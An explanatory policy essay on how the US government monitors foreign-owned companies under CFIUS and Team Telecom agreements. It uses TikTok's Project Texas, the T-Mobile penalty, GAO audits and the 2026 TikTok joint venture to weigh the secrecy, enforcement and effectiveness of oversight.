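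In both telephone cases, the government's mistrust came partly from the companies' own conduct. A company can address that kind of mistrust by answering officials honestly and keeping its promises, but it can't address mistrust of its owner's nationality without changing the owner. Newman relied on both kinds, citing the tracking of journalists and the demands of Chinese law. But from March 2023 the government would accept only a sale, and a more capable monitor could not have freed ByteDance from having to obey Chinese law.

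## The case that secret reports leave the public uninformed

TikTok's draft national security agreement would have given the company a monitor, but the monitor's reports would have gone to federal agencies, so the public would have learned little from them. An American deciding whether to keep the app could only have compared TikTok's assurances with what journalists and former employees said.

### What the law keeps secret

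Section 721(c) forbids the government to publish what companies file with CFIUS and exempts the material from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act. CFIUS reads this ban broadly, treating as confidential anything a company supplies while it negotiates a mitigation agreement or while the agencies monitor and enforce it. A monitor's report would presumably be confidential too, since CFIUS also protects information related to an agreement. CFIUS won't confirm that a review ended in an agreement, because that would reveal that the company had filed.

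The current regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Confidentiality* reproduces, makes exceptions for disclosure to Congress and in legal proceedings. Companies may also publish whatever they filed, and Momentus used this freedom when it described its four overseers to investors.

The public learns about compliance mainly from the CFIUS annual report. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes the public edition as an unclassified and anonymized version of the one Congress receives. The law requires the report to include only "a general assessment" of how well companies comply, along with statistics and a description of any penalties. The law firm Wiley notes in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* that the agencies found noncompliance on several of their site visits in 2025. A customer of one of the noncompliant companies could not have learned from the public report that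 its supplier had failed to comply.

Steven Aftergood (2010), who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, observed that a new Pentagon instruction on these reviews called for a transparent process "to the extent possible" but barred publication of anything that companies filed.

### Team Telecom's half-open system

Team Telecom's agreements are often public because they become conditions of an FCC licence. *Companies Will Feel The Weight Of Team Telecom Oversight* (Brown, Daly and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 120 companies had signed publicly available agreements by 2018 and that many more had reached other accommodations. But the evidence of compliance goes to the agencies, which read the companies' annual filings, request documents and visit sites.

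Brown and colleagues at Wiley, who advise companies with these agreements, describe a hypothetical company that has reported every year for five years that no foreign government asked it for call records. They recommend that the company check internally whether this is true. A customer could read the company's agreement at the FCC but not its annual reports, and so could not challenge a false one. The public usually learns of a breach only if the FCC acts, as it did against Marlink.

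Team Telecom's record suggests that agencies can publish the text of many security agreements and still negotiate new ones. The comparison with CFIUS is imperfect because a telephone company needs its licence and has to accept the FCC's procedures, while most CFIUS filings are voluntary. CFIUS argues that companies would be less willing to file if they expected publicity.

### How the public learned about Project Texas

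The public learned about Project Texas in pieces. BuzzFeed News described parts of the negotiations in June 2022, using leaked recordings. TikTok presented its version to selected researchers in January 2023. The draft agreement, dated August 2022, became public through the court case in June 2024, and the copy in the U.S. Supreme Court's appendix still has redactions. Congress had passed the law against TikTok two months earlier, so voters could not read the main alternative before their representatives rejected it.

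In the meantime, outsiders had to guess at important terms. In April 2023 Pirate Wires, a technology publication, tried to work out what TikTok meant by "limited exceptions" to its ban on outside access to US data. It studied ByteDance's job advertisements, found that many roles involved close work with TikTok, and inferred that ByteDance staff might have ample reason to request access. The inference was sensible, but the evidence was poor. By then the draft had listed exceptions in detail for eight months, and it would have answered much of the question.

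Even specialists could lose track of what was in force. Wang and Lee's law review article *The Exception That Persists* correctly describes Project Texas as a proposal, but a page later it refers to the hiring limits in "TikTok's mitigation agreement with CFIUS", an agreement TikTok never had.

No monitor ever reported on Project Texas, because none ever started work. Perault did not say what TikTok's first cybersecurity assessment found, and he warned that his whole account of the company's progress was based on TikTok's own statements.

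### The leaked recordings

Emily Baker-White of BuzzFeed News published the most detailed early evidence of access from China on June 17, 2022, in an article reprinted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2023). She reviewed leaked audio from more than 80 internal TikTok meetings, along with screenshots and other documents. In the recordings, nine employees made 14 statements indicating that engineers in China had access to US user data between September 2021 and January 2022. "Everything is seen in China," said one member of the department responsible for user safety.

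In October 2021, a TikTok executive had testified to the Senate that a US-based security team decided who could see this data. But eight employees on the recordings described situations in which American staff had to ask colleagues in China how the data was moving, because they lacked the permission or the knowledge to find out themselves.

Baker-White wrote that in the vast majority of cases, staff in China had opened the data as part of the effort to end such access. The recordings are therefore weak evidence of spying, but much better evidence that TikTok did not fully understand its own systems. A consultant TikTok had brought in to trace the data said that almost all the internal tools seemed to have "some backdoor". In four recordings, employees in charge of certain tools could not work out what parts of them did. A monitor starting work then would have had to test controls on access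 routes that the company had not yet mapped.

TikTok's spokeswoman, Maureen Shanahan, did not deny the access. She said the company wanted to remove any doubt about the security of US data and brought in "reputable, independent third parties" to test its defences. She gave no results from those tests. The consultant's firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, said something in the account was inaccurate but would not say what.

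Shortly before the article appeared, TikTok announced that all its US traffic now went to Oracle's cloud, but this did not address the main complaint. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told BuzzFeed News that where the data is stored does not matter if people in China can still access it.

Another account reached the public through Senator Josh Hawley in March 2023. He wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, that a former ByteDance employee had described a tool for switching between Chinese and American data at the click of a button. A Heritage Foundation paper in the same House collection quotes the letter. The claim came from one unnamed person, was relayed by a politician, and is hard to assess without knowing when that person had used the tool.

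### What former employees said

In April 2024 *Fortune* published two articles by Alexandra Sternlicht, based largely on interviews with former staff. For the first, about TikTok's continuing ties to ByteDance, Sternlicht (2024) spoke to 11 people. Evan Turner, a data scientist who worked at TikTok from April to September 2022, gave the most specific account. He said that about every two weeks he emailed spreadsheets to ByteDance staff in Beijing with the names, email addresses, IP addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of US users. On paper he reported to a manager in Seattle, whom he never met, but he said he actually answered to a ByteDance executive in Beijing.

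In Sternlicht's summary, many of the 11 said that TikTok's independence from China was "largely cosmetic". They were describing the company as they had known it, and some had left as early as 2021, so they were not judging Project Texas as TikTok later built it. According to Wang and Lee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House committee, saw the project itself as a "marketing scheme".

TikTok did not answer *Fortune*'s detailed questions and called the allegations "completely unfounded assertions brought forth by disgruntled ex-employees". TikTok had fired four of the witnesses, and four had filed complaints with government agencies. Those grievances do not make their accounts false, and anyone with access to the company's email records could have checked Turner's account against them.

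Other former employees defended the company. One manager, who joined in 2020 and left recently, said that Project Texas had made a "significant difference" to the security of US data. Two outside experts disagreed about Turner's spreadsheets. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University found the alleged transfers "very concerning", while Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech attributed them to the difficulties of a large organisation changing its habits.

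The second article, *TikTok's effort to wall off U.S. user data only focused on the "front door"* (Sternlicht, 2024), relied on Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance from March 2020 to June 2022, and an unnamed colleague who stayed until early 2023. According to the colleague, USDS had its own version of the office messaging system Lark, hosted in an Oracle data center in the United States, but its staff rarely used it because TikTok employees elsewhere could not join them. Both said that USDS used the version ByteDance controlled in China. A barrier could plausibly fail this way, because people who need to talk to their colleagues will use whatever system those colleagues use.

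TikTok called this report inaccurate and blamed "anonymous sources with a preconceived agenda", although Ryan had given his name. The company's statements about its progress were also confusing. In May 2023 a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that TikTok was still moving US user data. About a year later, the company's policy team wrote that the secure environment had been complete since January 2023. When Sternlicht asked about the difference, TikTok said that the environment was complete but that the company was still isolating the data inside it, with no date for finishing. The statements can be reconciled, but someone who read only one of them could easily have been misled.

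Nearly all the evidence that can be dated comes from before TikTok put its main barrier in place. According to its own timeline, the company cut off access to its Oracle environment for everyone outside USDS in October 2022. The recordings end nine months earlier, Ryan left in June, and Turner left in September. Only the unnamed colleague describes a later period, and that account covers just a few months. Critics could show that the old system leaked, but TikTok could respond that it had since replaced it. A monitor with access to the logs could have checked whether the new system worked.

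### Oracle's competing interests

Oracle came closest to being an outside overseer of Project Texas, but it had several interests in the outcome. In September 2020 it confirmed that it was part of a bid for TikTok, and Fortune (2020) reported that some analysts suspected it mainly wanted the hosting business. Three days later, sources told Fortune (2020) that the terms under discussion would also give Oracle full access to the source code to look for back doors. The plan would have made Oracle a commercial partner of the company it inspected.

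That deal fell through, but the roles remained combined. Axios' *Oracle begins auditing TikTok's algorithms* (2022) reported in August that Oracle had started "regular vetting and validation" of the models that recommend and moderate videos. Two days later, Techdirt's *Oracle Now Reviewing TikTok Algorithms And Content Moderation Practices* (2022) argued that Oracle had offered oversight "in exchange for a lucrative hosting deal" for a cloud business that lagged behind its rivals.

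A hosting company has an obvious reason to go easy on a large customer, while a possible buyer could benefit from a damaging report, which might help to force a sale or lower the price. From April 2024, when the law required ByteDance to sell, Oracle could plausibly have been both. It eventually took 15 percent of the US business, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*. This does not show that Oracle distorted a finding, but because the public had no findings to read, it could not judge whether Oracle's interests had affected them.

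The usual defence of the arrangement, that whoever runs the servers can see the most, depends on how much of the system the host controls. In a recording from January 2022, TikTok's head of global cyber and data defense said that Oracle was "just giving us bare metal", meaning physical machines on which TikTok would install its own software. A host that supplies only the machines sees little of what happens inside them. The draft agreement later gave Oracle a much larger role, but Oracle was already a supplier by then.

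A more independent reviewer would have had no hosting contract with TikTok and would have promised not to bid for the company during the work or for some years afterwards. Its fees could have come from an escrow account, as the draft required for the source code inspector. It could also have published a short statement saying what it had examined and whether it had finished.

### Discretion that outsiders cannot test

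Wang and Lee, legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, object more to the freedom that secrecy gives officials than to secrecy itself. They argue that once the government invokes national security, courts accept predictions of harm without concrete proof. Courts have long deferred to the government on national security, they note, including in earlier disputes over equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. They write that extending this deference to an app full of ordinary speech gives the state a "blank check" to regulate public discussion.

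The D.C. Circuit would not second-guess officials who predicted that monitoring TikTok would fail. Because monitors' reports are secret, there was no published record from other monitored companies to test that prediction against. If CFIUS had released even anonymous results, such as how often monitors discovered deliberate evasion and how long it took them, TikTok and the government would have had better evidence to argue about than competing expert opinions.

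Wang and Lee also argue that TikTok's difficulty came from distrust of China's legal system, which no corporate reform could overcome. If so, publication alone could not have saved the agreement, because even a favourable public report on USDS would not have revealed secret requests to ByteDance in Beijing.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open digital markets, objects to making policy through private deals. Its *TikTok's Project Texas* (2023) warned that other countries would copy the American demands and insist on inspecting US companies' code. The group argued that the United States, without a general privacy law, was creating rules for data case by case. It called Project Texas "a security theater" because it believed there was no threat to stop, unlike McMorris Rodgers, who doubted that the project would stop the threat.

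The case-by-case method matters to companies other than TikTok. In one of the leaked recordings, TikTok's national security lawyer predicted that the Commerce Department would soon issue rules for apps, under which "every Chinese company" would be able to operate in the United States. The lawyer hoped the TikTok talks would influence those rules. The government normally publishes proposed rules and invites comments. If the private negotiations had set the pattern, TikTok would have helped shape the terms for its competitors without their knowing what it had offered.

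### What survives the government's reply

Defenders of the system answer that a monitor works for the government and has no duty to inform the public. Officials have the legal power to act on a report, and they can combine it with intelligence they could never publish. These are good reasons to send them the full report first, but they don't justify keeping an agreement's existence secret from the users whose data it protects.

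Congress provides some oversight on the public's behalf. The confidentiality rule lets CFIUS share information with Congress, and CFIUS sends it a classified version of the annual report. If CFIUS recommends that the President block a deal, the classified version must say so, and CFIUS must provide a classified briefing on request. Legislators can learn much more than the public, but they cannot repeat classified details to voters. The reports also seem not to have satisfied legislators, since the Senate Banking Committee requested a GAO study.

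The strongest arguments for secrecy are that a monitor's full reports could help attackers and that companies would be less candid if competitors could read them. Both are convincing, especially before the company has fixed the weaknesses a report describes.

The arguments for secrecy are weak when applied to simpler facts. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company has a monitor, when the monitor last finished a review, or whether the company met its deadline for deleting old data. Much of the confusion over Project Texas concerned facts of this sort. TikTok gave different answers about whether it had finished separating US data, and an independent reviewer could have settled the matter with one dated sentence, without describing any defences.

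Publishing the reports would also let outsiders judge how officials respond to them. If a monitor reports a serious breach and the agencies decide to do nothing, only the monitor, the officials and the company know, and the company has good reason to stay quiet. Congress might find out if someone there asks the right question. The affected customers would probably learn of the breach only if the government imposed a penalty and chose to name the company.

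## Whether violations are found and punished

CFIUS has publicly named only one company it has fined, T-Mobile, and has described eight other penalties without naming anyone. Those cases, the FCC's actions against telecommunications companies and GAO's 2024 audit make up most of the public evidence on whether the government detects violations and responds to them.

The evidence suggests that CFIUS now punishes some of the violations it learns about, which it seldom did before 2023. There is much less evidence about who discovers violations. Supporters of monitored agreements expect companies to report their own mistakes and monitors to catch the rest, while critics expect a determined owner to escape detection.

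### The penalties CFIUS has published

From its creation in 1975 through 2022, CFIUS issued only two penalties, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. This is partly because the committee had few agreements to enforce in its first decades. But the number of agreements had been growing quickly since 2012, and CFIUS did not start issuing penalties regularly until 2023. The table lists the nine penalties that CFIUS describes on its website.

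| Year | Penalty | What the company had to do | What went wrong | How CFIUS learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Set up security policies and report to CFIUS | It repeatedly failed to set up the policies or report adequately | Not disclosed |
| 2019 | $750,000 | Restrict and monitor access to protected data while CFIUS reviewed its deal | It did neither adequately | Not disclosed |
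| 2023 | $990,000 | Keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website | The statement was missing on two occasions | Not disclosed, but the company did not report itself |
| 2023 | $200,000 | Complete the foreign owner's exit by a deadline | It missed the deadline | Not disclosed, but the company gave no timely notice |
| 2023 | $100,000 | Complete the foreign owner's exit by a deadline | It missed the deadline | Not disclosed, but the company gave no timely notice |
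| 2024 | $60 million | Prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data | T-Mobile failed to do so and reported some incidents late | Not disclosed |
| 2024 | $18 million | Move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | The assets were not properly moved when the deal closed | Not disclosed |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Keep a security director and a security committee on its board | The majority shareholders removed all the independent directors | Not disclosed |
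| 2024 | $1.25 million | Give CFIUS accurate information about a proposed deal | The filing contained five material misstatements, including forged documents | CFIUS's own investigation |

The nine penalties total about $91 million, and T-Mobile's makes up two-thirds of that. The five from before 2024 total about $3 million. CFIUS may waive part of the $18 million if the companies complete a sale and take other corrective steps.

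The list of penalties on CFIUS's website is incomplete. In its annual reports, CFIUS counted four penalties in 2023 and five in 2024, but the website describes only three for 2023 and four for 2024. T-Mobile may explain the gap for 2023, because CFIUS sent the company its first penalty notice that year. CFIUS has still not described at least one penalty from 2024, which was for breaking an agreement. Treasury officials told GAO that they may delay publication to protect the confidentiality of the deal and the companies.

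CFIUS has given dates for few of the breaches, so outsiders can rarely tell how long it took to respond. According to GAO, the 2018 penalty was for breaching a 2016 agreement, and the 2019 penalty was for violating a 2018 order.

### The T-Mobile case

T-Mobile signed its agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint, another mobile carrier, because the merged company would be partly foreign-owned. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile broke a material provision of the agreement. The company had not taken appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. CFIUS said the late reports delayed its efforts to investigate and limit the damage, and concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

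T-Mobile gave a much milder account. In a statement quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024), the company said that technical problems some years earlier had affected a few law enforcement requests for information. Both accounts could be accurate, because such a request can reveal whom the government is investigating, and exposing even a few might do serious harm.

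CFIUS sent T-Mobile its first penalty notice in 2023, settled the matter in 2024 and announced it that August, more than three years after the last breach. The delay matters less if T-Mobile repaired its systems in the meantime, and CFIUS says the company has worked with it to improve compliance. But such a late penalty is a weak warning to other companies, which could not have learned from the case while it was going on.

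In its announcement, CFIUS did not say who obtained the data, how many incidents there were, who noticed them first, or whether T-Mobile had an outside monitor at the time, so there is little basis for judging the monitoring. CFIUS complained that some reports were late, which suggests that the company did eventually report those incidents. If so, the company's own disclosures may have led to the largest penalty in the committee's history, which would be evidence that reporting duties work, though slowly.

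BNN Bloomberg reported that naming T-Mobile broke with CFIUS's past practice. The committee explains on its website that it may disclose more about a case when the company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had. This is a reasonable way to respect the confidentiality law, but it means that a company that breaks its agreement will probably stay anonymous unless it has told investors about the agreement.

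### What kinds of breach the government has caught

Eight of the nine penalties were for breaking an agreement or order, and at least five of those eight breaches were hard to hide. A monitoring agency should notice when a required report is poor, when a deadline for a sale passes, or when the security director it approved no longer sits on the board. An official who kept track of deadlines could have caught most of these without a monitor.

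Anyone with a web browser could have seen that the statement about foreign ownership was missing. CFIUS wanted it there so that customers would know who owned the company before trusting it with their data and technology. Customers presumably did not know that the company had promised to display the statement, so they had no reason to complain. If CFIUS had published that one promise, customers could have helped check it at no cost to the government.

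The amounts do not follow an obvious scale. The company that left the required statement off its website paid $990,000, while the two that failed to remove a foreign owner on time paid $200,000 and $100,000. CFIUS held several things against the first company, including its managers' involvement and its lack of training. But it found that the other two had repeatedly broken other terms and had long failed to make serious efforts to sell. It reduced their penalties partly because the pandemic had made selling difficult and, in one case, because the company was small and inexperienced.

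Small penalties of this kind may not deter an owner that would gain more from a violation. Suppose a foreign investor must sell a stake worth $20 million but expects the price to rise 5 percent if it waits a year. Waiting would earn it $1 million, so it would still be $900,000 ahead after a $100,000 penalty, and the security risk would last a year longer.

The $18 million case is better evidence for the supporters' view that owners have a lot to lose. The companies had promised to place certain sensitive assets in a protected subsidiary, out of the foreign buyer's reach, but failed to ensure this when the deal closed. CFIUS concluded that the buyer could have gained access to the assets. The companies agreed to pay the penalty, and the buyer agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary. CFIUS does not mention revoking the safe harbor in any case it has published, but its power to do so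 may well have helped it obtain the buyer's agreement.

The $8.5 million case is more troubling. The company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without a security director or a working security committee to carry out the oversight that the agreement required. TikTok's draft agreement would have barred the company from dismissing USDS's directors without the agencies' consent. But that clause would also have been a promise by the owner, and an owner willing to break its other promises might break that one too. The $8.5 million settlement also closed a CFIUS investigation into whether the company had improperly transferred intellectual property to third parties. CFIUS has not published its findings.

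Only a few of the published penalties concern the daily handling of data or technology, where a continuous monitor should be most useful. CFIUS does not credit a monitor with discovering any of those violations or blame one for missing them.

### Violations that end with a letter

Most violations do not lead to a fine. The agencies may instead send a formal letter stating that the company broke its obligations and that they will not pursue a penalty, or that they need more information before deciding. CFIUS says it has generally sent only a letter when the violation was a first offence, accidental and limited, and did not harm national security. Promptly reporting and fixing the violation also helps. If the company breaks its agreement again, CFIUS can count the earlier violation against it.

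Two of the examples on the committee's website sound fairly serious. One company failed to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. Another violated a CFIUS order by transferring assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons. CFIUS says the circumstances justified leniency in each case, and it may be right, but it has published too little for anyone else to judge.

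These letters give some support to the argument that confidentiality encourages companies to admit mistakes, because a company that reports an accidental violation has a realistic chance of avoiding both a fine and publicity. The strength of this incentive would be easier to judge if CFIUS published how many companies reported their own violations and what happened to those companies. GAO had the number of letters but left it out of its public report because Treasury considered it sensitive.

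Treasury officials told GAO that most violations were minor or technical, such as a missed reporting deadline, but that the total across all agreements was difficult to track. Agencies kept their records differently, and one violation reported by a company might turn out, after an investigation, to be several or none. Treasury was preparing to propose a common method. Until one was in use, officials could not have calculated how often companies broke their agreements, even with access to every confidential file.

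### Team Telecom's thin record of checking

The public evidence on Team Telecom is older and, in one respect, shows a worse record. In June 2020 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on Chinese state-owned carriers operating in the United States. It found that Team Telecom had visited two of them, China Telecom's American subsidiary and ComNet, only twice each in more than ten years, although both had signed security agreements before 2010.

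The Senate's findings show that the government had hardly tried to monitor these carriers, whose authorisations the FCC later revoked. Two visits in a decade cannot reveal much about how a telephone company handles its customers' records from day to day. The carriers' history is therefore better evidence that officials may sign an agreement and then neglect it. It gives weaker support to critics of monitoring, who cite the carriers as examples of owners that no agreement could restrain.

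In January 2026 the FCC was much more lenient with Marlink, which had failed to have at least 186 foreign employees vetted. Marlink settled for $175,000, or at most about $940 per employee, and had to accept a compliance plan. The payment could be less than the cost of running a proper vetting programme.

White & Case called the settlement the first Team Telecom enforcement ever, which is true only in a narrow sense, because the FCC had already revoked the Chinese carriers' authorisations and had settled with another operator, Liberty, in 2024. Even counting those earlier cases, the FCC has punished very few of the more than 120 companies that had signed public agreements by 2018.

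### Why decisions take so long

CFIUS can impose a penalty only if all its member agencies agree. In 2024 GAO found that the committee had no written process for reaching that agreement. The committee's published guidelines listed the factors that make a penalty larger or smaller, but they did not specify the steps in a decision, a time limit for each step, which officials must approve, or how to settle a dispute. Officials told GAO that the lack of a process had delayed their response to violations and taken up staff time.

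Departments can disagree about how to respond to a violation. One might want a large fine because a company exposed its data, while another that depends on the company for equipment might prefer a repair plan. Without a deadline or a rule for resolving the disagreement, the company can wait months to learn whether it faces a penalty. Still, CFIUS counted nine penalties in 2023 and 2024 without a written process, so the lack of one slowed enforcement but did not prevent it.

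The agencies were also short of staff. At the Defense Department, each case officer was responsible for about 27 agreements, against a goal of no more than 15. Reaching the goal would have required about 80 percent more officers, and officials said budget limits made hiring difficult. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff, and left the work to another agency with similar interests.

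Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff by the end of September 2024. Its officials told GAO that the added staff would make visits more frequent and rigorous and reduce CFIUS's reliance on third-party monitors. A year earlier, Paul Rosen had said publicly that CFIUS was relying on monitors more. Defense officials told GAO that the whole committee should decide whether to use monitors more or less, but Treasury had not told the other agencies about its plan to take a larger role in monitoring. The disagreement suggests that officials had not settled what monitors were for, or whether they were a first choice or a substitute for missing government staff.

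GAO made five recommendations, and Treasury accepted them all. According to GAO, Treasury had carried out three by the middle of 2025.

| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| Write down how the committee decides on enforcement | Open; by April 2025 Treasury had drafted procedures and asked the other agencies for comments |
| Write down how the committee reviews old agreements | Done; the committee agreed to consider each agreement for termination every two years |
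| State what the additional monitoring staff are meant to achieve | Done; Treasury also set a target caseload for each person |
| Analyse whether the larger staff is sufficient | Open; in April 2025 Treasury was reassessing its staffing levels |
| Coordinate staffing among the agencies | Done; the agencies began to follow a policy of meeting twice a year in June 2025 |

The committee therefore agreed on how to end agreements before it agreed on how to enforce them. This order makes some sense because ending unnecessary agreements frees staff to monitor the others. But GAO raised the enforcement process again with the Treasury Secretary in August 2025, and its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) still recommended procedures to ensure a timely response to violations.

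### How often officials visit

The number of site visits is one of the few measures of monitoring that CFIUS publishes every year. It almost doubled in 2024 and then fell back.

| Year | Agreements and conditions in force at year's end | Site visits | Years needed to visit each once at that rate | Penalties CFIUS counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 43 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 242 | 79 | 3.1 | 5 |
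| 2025 | 234 | 40 | 5.9 | None disclosed |

At the 2025 rate, the agencies would take about six years to make one visit under each of the 234 agreements. Treasury officials told GAO that visits should generally take place at least once a year, and the Defense Department aimed for one or two a year for each of its cases.

The average is misleading, however, because the agencies do not spread their visits evenly. They choose which companies to visit based on the type of risk, the complexity of the agreement and the company's past compliance. Treasury officials said some agreements need several visits a year and simple ones may need few or none.

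If the agencies had visited the ten most worrying companies twice each in 2025, they would have had 20 visits left for the other 224 agreements, or one visit per agreement every 11 years. The six-year average would then greatly understate how often the riskiest companies were visited and make checks on the rest look about twice as frequent as they were.

A count of visits also doesn't measure their quality, since a two-hour video call and a week on site with a team of engineers might each count as one visit.

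The government shutdown explains only part of the fall in visits in 2025. According to HSF Kramer, it lasted from October 1 to November 12, or about 12 percent of the year. If the agencies had kept up their 2024 pace for the rest of the year, they would have made about nine fewer visits, but the number fell by 39. CFIUS also reported considerable staff shortages, and a shutdown can disrupt work for weeks before and after. The committee's figure of more than 120 days of suspended deadlines appears to include two partial shutdowns in early 2026, so it does not measure the time lost in 2025.

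The number of agreements fell by only about 3 percent, which cannot account for the difference either. The 2024 figure may have been unusually high, perhaps because Treasury was adding staff, and 2025 may have been a return to the earlier level, but three years of data are too few to tell.

### Higher limits and a year without fines

In November 2024 Treasury issued a rule that increased the maximum penalties, as Reed Smith's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* notes. Before then, the maximum for breaking an agreement was generally $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The maximum for a false statement was $250,000. The buyer that submitted forged documents paid $1.25 million, the most CFIUS could demand for five misstatements.

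The new rule raised the fixed amount to $5 million per violation, so the same five misstatements could now cost $25 million. The change matters less for breaches of agreements covering large deals, because CFIUS could already impose a penalty as large as the deal. T-Mobile's merger with Sprint was worth billions of dollars and the committee settled for $60 million, so the legal maximum did not keep that penalty down.

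CFIUS disclosed no penalties for 2025, the first full year under the higher limits. A&O Shearman wrote in its article *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* that the committee did not appear to have imposed any, although officials had found noncompliance during a number of visits. But Pillsbury, in an article with the same title, cautioned that the lack of disclosure does not prove there were no penalties.

The 2025 report gives no number of penalties, probably because there were none. The law requires the annual report to describe any action to impose penalties, and CFIUS gave a number in each of the two previous years. The 2025 report does mention two formal findings that companies had broken the rules on mandatory filings. It also says that other cases were still under investigation, so penalties for conduct in 2025 may follow.

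The lack of penalties cannot be linked directly to the fall in visits. If other cases take as long as T-Mobile's did, a breach that officials discover on a visit may not lead to a penalty for two or three years, so fewer visits in 2025 would mean fewer penalties around 2027 or 2028. The America First policy of 2025 called for fewer open-ended agreements, but it included no promise to forgive companies that broke existing ones.

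### What the record cannot show

The number of penalties CFIUS imposes does not show how well monitoring works. If the agencies discover and penalise five serious violations in a year, the public figures are the same whether companies committed six or 50. A year without penalties is just as ambiguous, because it could mean good behaviour, poor detection or reluctance to punish.

The published figures would also leave out problems that a monitor gets a company to fix informally. For example, if a monitor notices that a former employee can still open a database, it may persuade the company to close the account that afternoon. If nobody had used the account, there may be no violation to record. This is probably the most common way monitors are useful.

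The gap matters most for the dispute over untrusted owners. CFIUS has published no case in which an owner secretly used its American company to help a foreign government. Supporters could take this as a sign that the agreements deter such conduct, and critics could answer that it went undetected. Officials might also have found a case and kept it classified. The published penalties do not show which explanation is correct.

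CFIUS could narrow the uncertainty without naming any company by publishing:

- the number of violations each year, by seriousness, with one method of counting for all agencies
- who first noticed each violation: the company, its monitor, an auditor, a government official or an outsider
- the time from the breach to its discovery, and from discovery to repair
- how many agreements have a monitor, and the same figures for agreements with and without one

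Comparing the total violations of companies with and without monitors could be misleading. The agencies tend to require monitors where the risk is greatest, so monitored companies might have more violations even if their monitors were excellent. A monitor also finds violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would raise the company's recorded total. It would be fairer to compare companies with similar risks and to look at how quickly someone noticed each breach.

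Treasury may already have much of this information. In 2023 its officials told GAO they were building a database of monitors, site visits, compliance incidents and enforcement actions. CFIUS now says it has a committee-wide system for managing monitoring and enforcement cases. If the agencies record violations consistently, publishing anonymous totals from this system would probably take little extra work.

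Estimating how many violations nobody has found is harder, but two independent checks on the same company can help. Suppose a monitor finds 20 violations in a year and an auditor, working separately, finds 15, 10 of which the monitor also found. The auditor found half of the monitor's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all violations, which would put the total at about 30. Together they found 25 different violations, which suggests that about five were missed by both.

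This calculation assumes that all violations are equally easy to find. A carefully hidden transfer would tend to escape both checkers, so the true number would be higher than the estimate. The method also fails if the same firm does both jobs, as Momentus expected its monitor to do.

Staging violations would be a more direct test. With the agencies' permission, and without warning the monitor, a tester abroad could use a password the company had forgotten about to open a database of invented patient records. Repeating this at many companies would show how often monitors notice and how long they take to report it. It would not show whether a monitor could recognise a seemingly ordinary business request that secretly served a foreign government.

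## Whether a change of owner removes the need for monitors

TikTok proposed outside overseers to make its app safe, but the government insisted on a new owner. The American business has had new owners since January 22, 2026. Because they kept much of Project Texas, the sale does not isolate the effect of changing owners, but it shows which controls the parties were willing to drop after the change.

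### A year of delays

The 2024 law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. President Trump extended it five times in 2025, on January 20, April 4, June 19, September 16 and September 25. According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), Trump never made the certification and each time told the Attorney General not to enforce the law. Brendan Ballou represents people who are suing over the deal.

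The companies that kept TikTok running risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent Apple, Google, Oracle and other companies letters giving a legal rationale for not enforcing the law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called this rationale a radical theory of presidential power. Oracle therefore depended on the administration not to enforce the law in the same year that it negotiated to buy part of TikTok.

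The September 25 order approved the outline of a deal. Vice President JD Vance valued the new company at about $14 billion, far below some earlier projections of $35 billion to $40 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs TikTok Order With US App Valued at $14 Billion* (2025). Some in Congress already doubted that the deal was legal. Associated Press' *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025) quotes a spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China as saying there could be no "shared algorithm with ByteDance".

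TikTok signed the agreement in December, according to an internal memo reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, was formed on January 22, 2026, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). That was a year and three days after the legal deadline.

### What ByteDance kept

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15 percent of the joint venture. ByteDance owns 19.9 percent. Existing TikTok investors hold about 30 percent, according to Canadian Lawyer's *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*. Roughly half of the new company therefore belongs to ByteDance or to investors who already had money in TikTok. Investors who still profit from ByteDance's other business may be reluctant to cut all ties with it.

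ByteDance's share is just under the legal limit of 20 percent. The law also requires the sale to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The deal is much harder to defend on this requirement, because ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. ByteDance's side of the business also keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and makes the American app work with the rest of TikTok.

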